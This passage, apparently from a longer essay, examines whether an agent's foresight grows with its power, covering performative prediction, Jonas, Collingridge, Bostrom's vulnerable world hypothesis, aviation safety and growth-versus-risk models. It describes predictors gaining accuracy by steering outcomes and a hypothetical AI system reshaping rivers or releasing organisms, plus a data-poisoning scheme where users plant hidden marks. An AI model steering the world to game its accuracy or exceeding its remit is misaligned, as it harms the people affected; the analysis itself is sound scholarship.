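The optimal model's forecast for heads is 10 points too high, but the inflated forecast makes heads more likely, and a more lopsided coin is easier to predict. So a predictor scored on accuracy can score higher by changing the world than by describing it correctly.

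*When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025), a review of 84 works, discusses models that predict whether a patient will die. A high forecast can lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient then dies as predicted. Suppose 40% of a group of patients would die with treatment and 95% without it, and doctors stop treatment when the forecast is above 50%. Forecasts of 40% and 95% would both come true, but the 95% forecast would have the lower squared error, at about 0.05 against 0.24. A hospital that checked only accuracy would therefore prefer the model under which more than twice as many patients die. Although that model predicted the deaths, it did not predict that its own forecast would cause most of them, so they are still an unforeseen consequence.

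Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. In another of Fybish and Susnjak's examples, a model predicts that a patient will soon be back in hospital, so staff arrange follow-up care and the patient stays well. The forecast was useful, but in the records it looks wrong. A model retrained on those records might rate similar patients as low-risk, and they would then not get the follow-up care.

### When retraining settles

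Developers usually deal with changing data by retraining their models. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this works under conditions that depend on three quantities:

- ε, the sensitivity, is the most the data can shift for each unit of change in the model's settings.
- γ, the curvature, is a minimum for how sharply the error rises as the settings move away from the best ones.
- β, the smoothness, is the most the slope of the error can change for each unit of change in the data or the settings.

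If ε is less than γ/β, repeated retraining always settles on a single stable model. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that model by at most εβ/γ. If this ratio is 0.5, ten rounds shrink the distance about a thousandfold, but if it is 0.95, the same reduction can take 135 rounds. If the ratio is 1 or more, retraining in some cases never settles.

For example, suppose every driver takes a road when an app forecasts less than a 50% chance of a jam, and nobody takes it otherwise. If the app forecasts no jam, everyone takes the road and it jams. After retraining, the app forecasts a jam, so everyone avoids the road and it stays empty. The forecast switches with each retraining and is wrong every time.

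Even when retraining settles, the result may be bad, as the 95% death forecast was. Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, point out that checking whether a model is stable requires only the data it produces. Checking whether it is optimal requires knowing how the world would respond to every other model. Developers who can simulate that response well enough can search for a better model without trying each candidate on real people. A more capable agent should have an advantage here, but only if it simulates people's reactions correctly.

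*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) rejects the search for an equilibrium. It treats influence on the world as a permanent part of using a model, and one that institutions have to keep managing. The hospital example gives this view some support, because someone outside the model has to ask whether the patients' deaths could have been prevented.

### Why influence grows with power

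Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, define a firm's performative power as the most it could change people's data, on average, by any action available to it:

P = max over actions f of the average over people u of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))]

Here z(u) is a person's current data and z_f(u) is what the data would be if the firm took action f. For a video site, the difference between them could be how much a new ranking method would change the hours people spend on some type of video. In a simple market model, a monopoly has the most power, especially if it can tailor its decisions to each person. Competition reduces this power, and two firms can be enough to bring it to zero if their services are perfect substitutes.

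A predictor's power to influence outcomes can be considerable. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey, *Performative Prediction*, describes a calculation suggesting that Google could influence about 30% of the traffic to a price-comparison site by changing where the site appears in search results. The calculation is based partly on measured clicks and partly on assumed market shares.

Performative power measures the largest total change a predictor can cause, while the sensitivity ε measures the change per unit of adjustment to the model. But if two predictors choose from the same range of models and one can move people much further, its ε will usually be larger too. For example, a traffic forecast can empty a road if a million drivers read it, but has almost no effect if only ten do. The more powerful predictor's ε is therefore more likely to exceed γ/β, the threshold beyond which retraining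 may not settle.

The cost of ignoring this influence rises quickly. Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, consider a case in which each unit added to a forecast adds α units to the outcome. A developer trains a new model on data from when an older one was in use. If nobody allows for the influence of the forecasts, switching to the new model adds a squared error of

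α² × (average squared difference between the two models' forecasts)

Doubling the influence quadruples this error, and a tenfold increase multiplies it by a hundred. In the harm accounting, greater reach can therefore raise p as well as N and D.

An agent that knows about its influence still has to measure it, and its own records may not be enough. If a lender's model always gives the same forecast to people with the same income, everyone on a low income pays the higher rate. The lender then can't tell from its records whether low income or high interest caused the defaults. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the forecasts' effect is in general impossible to identify when forecasts follow from the data in this way. The lender can identify it by making some forecasts partly random, so that similar people pay different rates. Grouping forecasts into a few bands can also work, since people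 just above and below a cutoff are otherwise much alike. Such experiments are practical for a lender but not for an agent that releases organisms into rivers.

*Performative Learning Theory* (Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues, 2026) shows that the more a model changes the people in a small trial, the less can be learned from them about everyone else. In the worst case, people in the trial behave as the model predicted and the wider population does the opposite. The paper illustrates this with data on 60,147 German residents who had lost their jobs. Only 3% of the records changed within two weeks, but those changes accounted for 0.29 of the 0.30 upper limit on the model's extra error in the wider population, on a scale where a guess of 50% has an error of 0.69. The limit covers the worst case, so the actual extra error could be far smaller.

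Retraining on people the model has already affected weakens the guarantee for the model but provides evidence about how strongly people respond. Rodemann and colleagues therefore suggest using the first version of the model and estimating its influence from the later data.

Even if the wheat system had got the biology exactly right, its trial on forty fields would not have shown how farmers across a whole basin would react to a forecast of record harvests. If they ploughed up pasture beside the river to plant wheat, they would bring the bacterium closer to the water.

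### Can a public forecast come true?

The economist Oskar Morgenstern argued in 1928 that reliable economic forecasting was impossible because any forecast with enough authority would change the economy. As Hardt and Mendler-Dünner recount, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani replied in 1954 that a public forecast can still come true, and Herbert Simon reached the same conclusion about election forecasts that year.

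Let ŷ be the published forecast and R(ŷ) the outcome that follows it, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A forecast comes true if R(ŷ) = ŷ. At ŷ = 0 the outcome can't be below the forecast, and at ŷ = 1 it can't be above it. If R has no jumps, at least one forecast must therefore come true.

Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote without a published forecast, but she loses half a point for every point a forecast puts her above 50%, because some supporters stay at home. If a pollster publishes a forecast of 60%, she gets 55%. The forecast is accurate if the pollster publishes 56.7%, because she then loses 3.3 points from her original 60%.

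Some theories have become more accurate because people used them. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* cites the sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Yuval Millo, who found that a formula for pricing financial options "made itself true" by shaping how traders behaved.

The 1954 result shows that a correct forecast exists, but the forecaster has to know how people will respond in order to find it. The result can also fail if people react suddenly at some threshold, as the drivers did. Even a forecast that comes true may describe an outcome nobody wants.

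To avoid an accident, though, an agent needs to know what would happen if it took each action, and those forecasts don't have to come true. A warning that a release would destroy the fisheries is still correct if the agent cancels the release because of it. Kehrenberg and colleagues suggest a similar remedy for the lender, which could forecast the chance of default at each interest rate. They think it would be harder to allow for customers who change their behaviour because they know the model exists. So conditional forecasts remove part of the problem, but an agent that affects many people still has to predict how they will all respond to it.

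### Predicting one's own discoveries

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) that even the best predictor cannot predict the future course of history. He reasoned that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that no scientist or calculating machine can predict its own future results by scientific methods. Anyone who could work out today exactly what they will discover tomorrow would already have discovered it. Popper accepted that more limited social predictions are possible.

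An obvious objection is that people can know a lot about a discovery without knowing what it will be. A doctor who orders a blood test knows when the result will arrive and roughly how likely each answer is. If an agent's beliefs are consistent, the probability it gives something today equals the average of the probabilities it expects to give it later:

P_today(A) = E[P_later(A)]

If an agent thinks a dangerous theory has a 1% chance of being true and is about to run a conclusive test, it should expect a 1% chance of learning that the theory is true. It can plan for both results without knowing which it will get.

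One predictor may also foresee another's discoveries, as a chemistry teacher knows what pupils will find in an experiment. A superintelligence might foresee much of what human scientists will learn. It still couldn't foresee all of its own discoveries, and this limit would probably matter more as it did more of the research.

Popper's argument is weaker for accidents than it first appears, because an agent can study an invention's effects before using it and doesn't have to foresee the invention years ahead. The argument matters more when an action today relies on knowledge that nobody has yet. For example, if the wheat system released its bacterium expecting someone to invent a way to remove it later, the system would be relying on a discovery that might never come.

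### Making the world easier to predict

Power can also improve an agent's foresight, because it allows the agent to change the world into one it can predict. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner treat learning and steering as two routes to accuracy. If φ is the model now in use and θ is a possible replacement, the replacement's performative risk is

PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(φ)) + [Risk(θ, D(θ)) − Risk(θ, D(φ))]

The first term is the new model's error on today's data, which learning can reduce. The part in brackets is how much the model's error changes once it has altered the data, and steering can make this change negative.

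The coin shows how the two can conflict. If the model with θ = 0.2 is in use, heads comes up 75% of the time when the signal is +1. On those data the optimal model, with θ = 0.4, has an error of 0.21, which is worse than the current model's 0.19. Once people start using the optimal model, the coin's odds change and that model's error falls to 0.17, but a forecaster who compared the models only on past data would keep the current one.

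Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner prove that performative power limits how much a predictor can gain by steering. A model trained only on current data has a performative risk at most 4LP above the best possible, where L is how strongly the error depends on the data and P is the performative power. A firm with no performative power can therefore do no better than learn from current data, but a firm with a lot of it may gain much more by steering. A video site, for example, could make its audiences easier to predict by rewarding people for making consistent videos.

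People have long made physical environments more predictable too. A greenhouse protects a crop from the weather, and rails keep a train on a known path. Unlike feedback control, which corrects errors after they appear, these measures remove some of the causes of error. An agent with enough reach might do the same on a much larger scale, for example by replacing a wild river with a system of canals and pumps that it understands. This is a strong reply on behalf of the negligible-accident view, because it gives a reason for foresight to grow with reach.

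### What steering leaves out

An agent that steers outcomes gets better at predicting whatever it measures. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner note that a default costs the lender money and also impoverishes the borrower, but ordinary models leave out the borrower's loss. Similarly, a video site could make viewing hours more predictable by recommending addictive videos, whatever the effect on viewers.

Average accuracy can also improve while rare disasters become more likely. If the wheat system persuades every farmer in the basin to plant the same variety, ordinary harvests become easier to forecast, but a disease that attacks that variety can destroy the whole crop. The agent must also predict the effects of changing the world to make it more predictable. Before it can benefit from replacing a river with canals, it has to carry out the replacement, which nobody has tested.

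People may also resist. Borrowers can change how they manage their accounts to improve their scores without becoming any more likely to repay. They can also act together. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe a model in which some of a platform's users add a hidden mark to their data and pair it with the prediction they want, so that the platform learns to connect the two. If α is now the share of users who take part and ξ is how often the mark occurs in ordinary data, the chance that a marked item gets the desired prediction is at least

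1 − ξ × (1 − α)/α

With a mark that occurs once in 10,000 ordinary items, 1% of users can succeed about 99% of the time. The formula already assumes that the platform learns perfectly from the data it receives, so learning better wouldn't protect it. It would have to distrust the data instead, which the model doesn't allow for.

Other powerful agents may be harder to deal with than users. Competition reduces each firm's ability to steer outcomes, but it can make the firms' combined effect less predictable. *Multi-agent Performative Prediction* (Piliouras and Yu, 2022) studies several decision-makers who predict the same outcome and influence it. Under some conditions they settle on the best result for everyone, but if they update their models too aggressively, the system can become unstable and even chaotic.

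Suppose five navigation apps forecast the delay on the same road. Each minute an app adds to its forecast keeps enough drivers away to cut the real delay by 15 seconds. A forecast of 20 minutes would come true if all five published it, but they start at 30. The real delay is then only 7.5 minutes, so they all switch to 7.5, and drivers crowd onto the road until the delay is nearly 36 minutes. The swings keep growing, although the forecasts of a single app on its own would settle on an accurate value.

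If each app instead moves its forecast only halfway towards the latest delay, the forecasts go from 30 minutes to about 19 and then to about 20. But an app gains little by being the only one to do this. If the other four keep adopting the latest delay in full, the swings continue, and the app's own drivers see a forecast that is slower to reflect actual delays.

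## Whether human power has outgrown human foresight

Humanity is the only agent on record whose power has grown by many orders of magnitude. In March 1945, the most powerful bomb yet used in war had the force of less than ten tonnes of TNT. By the end of August the figure was about 21,000 tonnes, and in 1961 the Soviet Union tested a bomb of about 50 million tonnes. If foresight normally keeps up with power, there should be evidence of it in human history.

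### A short arm and a long one

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that human foresight had fallen behind human power. *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1973) starts from a chorus in Sophocles' *Antigone* that marvels at how people cross the sea and plough the earth. To the Greeks, this seemed to leave the sea and the earth unharmed. People judged an action by its effects on those nearby, and nobody blamed them for harm that a well-meant act did much later. Their power didn't reach far, so they had little need to predict far ahead.

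The effects of modern technology cover the planet, last for generations and often can't be undone. They also accumulate, so even when people repeat what they did before, they act in a world that their earlier actions have changed, and their experience may no longer apply. Jonas concludes that the greater the scale of people's actions, the more they have a duty to know about the effects. He doesn't think they can fully meet this duty, because "predictive knowledge falls behind the technical knowledge" that gives them their power. He therefore thinks they also have a duty to recognise their ignorance and treat it as a reason for restraint.

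Jonas later turned this into a rule of listening to the forecasts that warn of catastrophe over those that don't. Bertrand Guillaume (2019), in *The Roots of Hans Jonas' Ethics of the Future, and Precaution*, contrasts the rule with the precautionary principle, under which governments take provisional measures and adjust them as scientists learn more. Jonas didn't expect the uncertainty to go away, and he thought the mere possibility of the worst case was enough reason to heed the warning. His rule is stricter than Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, which ignores possibilities that fall below its threshold.

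A successful warning can look foolish afterwards. A review of his main book in the Claremont Review of Books quotes his reply that people issue prophecies of doom to prevent the doom, so it is unjust to mock them when things turn out well. This is fair, but it makes his view harder to test, because when a predicted disaster doesn't happen, the warning may have worked or may have been wrong.

Jonas asserts that prediction lags behind power but doesn't try to measure the lag. People in the distant past also did more harm than the chorus suggests. The first settlers of New Zealand hunted the moa, a group of giant flightless birds, to extinction within about two centuries, presumably without foreseeing it. Their power was small but still exceeded their foresight. Modern technology has certainly increased the harm people can do, but it's less clear that it has widened the gap between power and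 foresight.

His rule also doesn't help people choose when every option comes with a forecast of catastrophe. Refusing a new technology, for example, might leave people exposed to an epidemic or a war that the technology could have prevented.

### Imagining the effects, and changing course

Günther Anders, another German philosopher, had described a different gap in *Die Antiquiertheit des Menschen* ("The Obsolescence of Man") in 1956. He argued that people can make things whose effects they can't imagine, and he called this the Promethean gap. For example, a bomber crew can kill a hundred thousand people, but nobody can picture that many deaths, let alone mourn them.

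The officers who plan the raid may predict the number of deaths quite accurately, so the deaths are not unforeseen. Anders's gap matters for self-restraint, because agents who are unmoved by a prediction won't be stopped by it. Jonas took up the same problem in *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979). People don't naturally fear for those who will live centuries from now, so he thought they had a duty to imagine distant harms vividly enough to fear them. Ferguson (2025) explains in *Toward a "strong" normativity of fear in Hans Jonas and Aristotle* that Jonas considered fear a useful place to start moral thinking but didn't think it should settle moral questions. Jonas expected slow damage from ordinary industry to be much harder to prevent than nuclear war, because preventing it would require whole societies to live differently.

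David Collingridge's *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) describes a dilemma of timing. While a technology is new, people could easily change it, but they don't yet know what harm it will do. Once the harm is obvious, so much depends on the technology that changing it is slow and expensive. If the use of a new chemical doubles every three years and its harm takes 15 years to appear, people will by then be using 32 times as much of it as they did at the start. Collingridge's remedy relied less on better forecasts than on choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply when forecasts are wrong.

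Leaded petrol fits only the second half of the dilemma. Public-health experts were warning against it by 1925, two years after it went on sale, but governments were slow to act, and drivers could still buy it somewhere in the world until 2021. Chemists did not warn that CFCs could damage the ozone layer until 1974, more than forty years after companies began using them. Governments agreed to limit these gases in 1987, and the ozone layer is now slowly recovering. A late correction can therefore work, at least when substitutes exist and the damage can heal.

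### Bombs that nobody suspected

Nick Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis, from a 2019 paper, is about technologies that people might discover, rather than the existing ones that concerned Collingridge. The hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, people will at some point gain abilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless they first change how the world is governed.

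*Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (Nielsen, 2023) describes the features of today's world that Bostrom has in mind. States can't reliably stop small groups from breaking the law, and countries have no dependable way to solve global problems together. People's motives also vary widely, and a few people would destroy civilisation even if doing so badly harmed them. Bostrom leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, but thinks it unreasonable to be confident that it's false.

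Nielsen's main thought experiment is a world in which nuclear weapons are easy to make. The Manhattan Project, which built the first ones, cost more than $20 billion in 2023 money. Little of that was the unavoidable cost of energy, since he calculates that electricity with the energy of a one-kilotonne explosion would cost only about $50,000. The hard part was producing the nuclear material, and nobody knew beforehand that it would be hard. If it had been easy, the physicists who discovered fission would have given small groups the power to destroy cities.

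Nielsen also points out that a few decades before 1945, almost nobody suspected such an explosion was possible. To someone who knew only the physics of 1900, it would have sounded absurd that bringing two lumps of metal together fast enough could destroy a city. This is good evidence that people can't foresee the most important technologies far in advance. But Szilard thought of the chain reaction 12 years before the first bomb, and the bomb's designers knew roughly what it would do. As with Popper's argument, avoiding an accident only requires foreseeing it before anyone is able to cause it.

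Nielsen imagines a planet whose inhabitants might not foresee a disaster they could easily cause. The air is carbon dioxide, and the sand is magnesium grains with a thin protective coating. Carbon dioxide puts out ordinary fires, so the inhabitants have never seen one. But burning magnesium is hot enough to split carbon dioxide and use its oxygen, so a little pure oxygen and a strong spark could start a fire that spread across the planet. Nielsen argues that this fire would seem impossible until the inhabitants understood the chemistry, and would then be trivial to start. A scientist could also start it by accident while producing the oxygen and the spark for another experiment.

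The planet's long survival would be little evidence of safety, because nature might never have produced the right trigger. Nielsen makes a similar point about Ice-9, an imaginary form of water that converts ordinary water into more of itself. Water molecules can be arranged in so many ways that only a tiny fraction of the arrangements have occurred by chance in billions of years, but someone who understands water could design the dangerous ones directly. The cosmic-ray argument for the safety of colliders therefore doesn't apply to such designs.

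Most of the disasters in Bostrom's hypothesis are deliberate attacks, but the scientists whose discovery made an attack easy might have meant only to understand nature. If humanity counts as one agent, it would then have gained a power without foreseeing what some of its members would do with it.

### Safer flights and storms

Aviation is the best evidence that foresight can grow faster than human power. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra (2024) found that commercial flying killed one passenger for every 350,000 boardings from 1968 to 1977. From 2018 to 2022, it killed one for every 13.7 million, about one thirty-ninth of the earlier risk. Fatal accidents are also rare per flight. The International Air Transport Association, which represents airlines, counted seven in 40.6 million flights in 2024, or about one in six million.

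Meanwhile, airlines carried about 310 million passengers in 1970 and about 4.5 billion in 2019. At the earlier risk, 310 million boardings would lead to almost 900 deaths a year. At the later risk, 4.5 billion would lead to about 330. Expected deaths fell by nearly two-thirds even though boardings rose about 15-fold, as the negligible-accident view predicts. Perrow presumably would not have expected such progress from a system as complex and tightly coupled as an airliner.

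Deaths from natural disasters have fallen too. The World Meteorological Organization (2021) found that weather, climate and water disasters killed over 50,000 people a year in the 1970s and under 20,000 a year in the 2010s. The world's population grew by about 80% between those decades, so the yearly death rate fell from about 12 per million people to less than three. Better forecasts and warnings explain much of the decline. A cyclone in 1970 killed at least 300,000 people in what is now Bangladesh, while Cyclone Sidr, a storm of similar strength, killed a few thousand there in 2007.

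The disaster figures are weaker evidence than they look. People don't choose when a cyclone arrives, and forecasters have many earlier cyclones to learn from. Forecasting one tests how well people understand nature, not how well they predict the effects of their own actions.

People chose to fly, but they learned to do it safely from many crashes. In 1954 two Comets, the first type of jet airliner to carry paying passengers, broke up in the air within three months of each other. Investigators put a Comet's fuselage in a tank of water and raised and lowered the pressure to simulate thousands of flights, until a crack spread from the corner of an opening and the cabin burst. Engineers have designed cabins differently since.

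If airliners had started out with 100 equally dangerous hidden faults, and engineers had found and removed one after each crash, halving the risk would have taken 50 crashes. Aviation could learn this way because a crash usually kills at most a few hundred people, and others can study the wreckage. Humanity couldn't learn about engineered organisms or planetary fires from 50 catastrophes.

Aviation also sometimes becomes less safe when it introduces something new, because even a very experienced industry can fail to foresee what a change will do. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, killing 346 people, because new software pushed the nose down in response to a single faulty sensor. The second crash came less than five months after the first, before Boeing had fixed the fault.

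The record supports the negligible-accident view where each failure is small and people can repeat the activity many times. It provides little evidence about new actions with very large effects. People can learn some things without a disaster, as when pilots report near misses or engineers test parts until they break, but someone has to recognise a near miss as one.

### Would faster growth make a catastrophe less likely?

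Jonas's call for restraint assumes that holding back is safer. The economists Philip Trammell and Leopold Aschenbrenner dispute this in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2024), arguing that speeding up technology may raise the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe for a while, but often lowers the chance that one ever happens. They define an existential catastrophe as one that kills everyone or permanently reduces the world's welfare to about zero.

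Their simplest case includes only state risks, which people face for as long as they stay at a given level of technology. Let h(A) be the yearly risk at technology level A, and v(A) the speed at which people pass through that level. They spend 1/v(A) years there per unit of progress, so the chance that they never suffer a catastrophe is

exp(−∫ h(A)/v(A) dA)

If people double their speed at every level, they halve the sum in the exponent. For example, if the yearly risk of catastrophe during a dangerous period is 0.2%, the total risk is about 18% if they take 100 years to get through it and about 10% if they take 50. If they stop halfway and the yearly risk stays the same, a catastrophe becomes more likely than not within 350 years and is eventually almost certain.

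In the second case, a society can also give up some consumption to buy safety. An earlier abstract by Aschenbrenner and Trammell (2024), also titled *Existential Risk and Growth*, gives two reasons why richer societies would buy more. Extra consumption matters less to them, and they have a better future to lose. Suppose a year of life at consumption c is worth ln c, with c = 1 the point at which life is barely worth living. Giving up 1% of consumption lowers that value by about 0.01 at any c. But a year of life is worth about 0.7 at c = 2 and 3.0 at c = 20, so the richer society would give up 1% for a cut in risk about four times smaller than the poorer society would require.

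Risk can rise while a society is developing dangerous technologies and fall once it is rich enough to spend heavily on safety. Trammell and Aschenbrenner call this an existential risk Kuznets curve, after the curve of the same shape that economists use to describe inequality and pollution. With faster growth, the safe period comes sooner.

Their third case adds transition risks, the step risks of introducing new technologies. If each new technology carries a fixed risk, a faster pace doesn't change the total risk from introducing them. But if a faster pace makes each one more dangerous, there is a best pace. The figures below are invented. They assume that at the current pace, existing dangers contribute 0.20 to the exponent and new technologies contribute 0.05, and that the risk of each new technology is proportional to the pace.

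| Pace of progress | Existing dangers | New technologies | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the current pace | 0.40 | 0.025 | 35% |
| Current pace | 0.20 | 0.05 | 22% |
| Twice the current pace | 0.10 | 0.10 | 18% |
| Four times | 0.05 | 0.20 | 22% |
| Eight times | 0.025 | 0.40 | 35% |

This matches a later version of the paper, in which Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) find that the safest growth rate is typically positive and may easily be high. Below that rate, faster growth makes people both richer and safer. Trammell and Aschenbrenner think acceleration usually raises total risk only if policy fails badly enough or if acceleration adds to the risk directly.

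David Thorstad, a philosopher, criticised a 2020 version of the model for assuming that consumption drives the risk. According to *Summary: High risk, low reward*, he thinks the growth of technology more plausibly drives the most worrying risks. If so, the model gives no strong reason to expect them to fall. A reader in the discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to X-risk and growth* argued that the case for speed may fail if risk is low today and the peak ahead is very high. He also suggested spending a larger share on safety without changing the rate of growth. An early draft by Aschenbrenner allowed that an eventual catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk rises steeply with the size of the economy and the returns to research diminish quickly.

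The model is less reassuring about unforeseen consequences than its headline result suggests. A society can buy protection only from dangers it knows about or suspects. If everyone believes that the wheat system's bacterium is harmless, a rich country won't spend more than a poor one on keeping it out of the river, though the rich country may have better water monitoring that catches the problem early. The harm from an untried action is also mostly a transition risk, the kind that speed reduces least and can easily make worse.

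The model weakens the case for permanent restraint more than the case for a short pause. With the figures above, stopping for ten years at a yearly risk of 0.2% adds 0.02 to the exponent. New technologies add 0.05 at the current pace, so the pause would lower the exponent overall if what people learned during it cut that 0.05 by more than 40%.

### Eight billion people and one agent

Humanity is many agents, so its record may understate what a single capable AI system could foresee. The knowledge needed to prevent an accident often exists but doesn't reach the people who decide. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in January 1986, engineers at the company that made its booster rockets warned that the seals might fail in the cold. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. A single agent with the engineers' knowledge would have had it when deciding whether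 to launch.

People also do dangerous things because they fear one another. In a discussion of the growth model in *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, one commenter argued that countries may keep building dangerous weapons however rich they become, because they're afraid of being conquered. Some of what looks like poor foresight in human history is therefore poor coordination. An agent without rivals wouldn't have this problem, so a single AI might avoid it, though several competing AI systems might not.

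In other ways, the historical record probably makes a single agent look safer than it would be. People have usually had time to learn from one technology before the next arrived. Suppose a harm takes ten years to appear. A society that introduces a major technology every 20 years sees the harm from each one before it introduces another. An agent that introduces one every year will have added about ten more by the time the first harm appears. Although the agent may think a thousand times faster than people do, natural systems such as rivers still take just as long to respond to a change.

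Divided authority has also protected people. Doctors in West Germany and dozens of other countries gave pregnant women the sedative thalidomide from the late 1950s, and more than 10,000 babies were born with severe defects. Most American families escaped because Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US drug regulator, refused to approve the drug without better evidence. The disagreement between countries in effect made the United States a control group, though no central authority had planned it. A single agent that trusted its own forecast might have given the drug to everyone at once. It could get the same protection by deliberately leaving some places untreated for ten years, but this might not work for an organism that spreads by itself.
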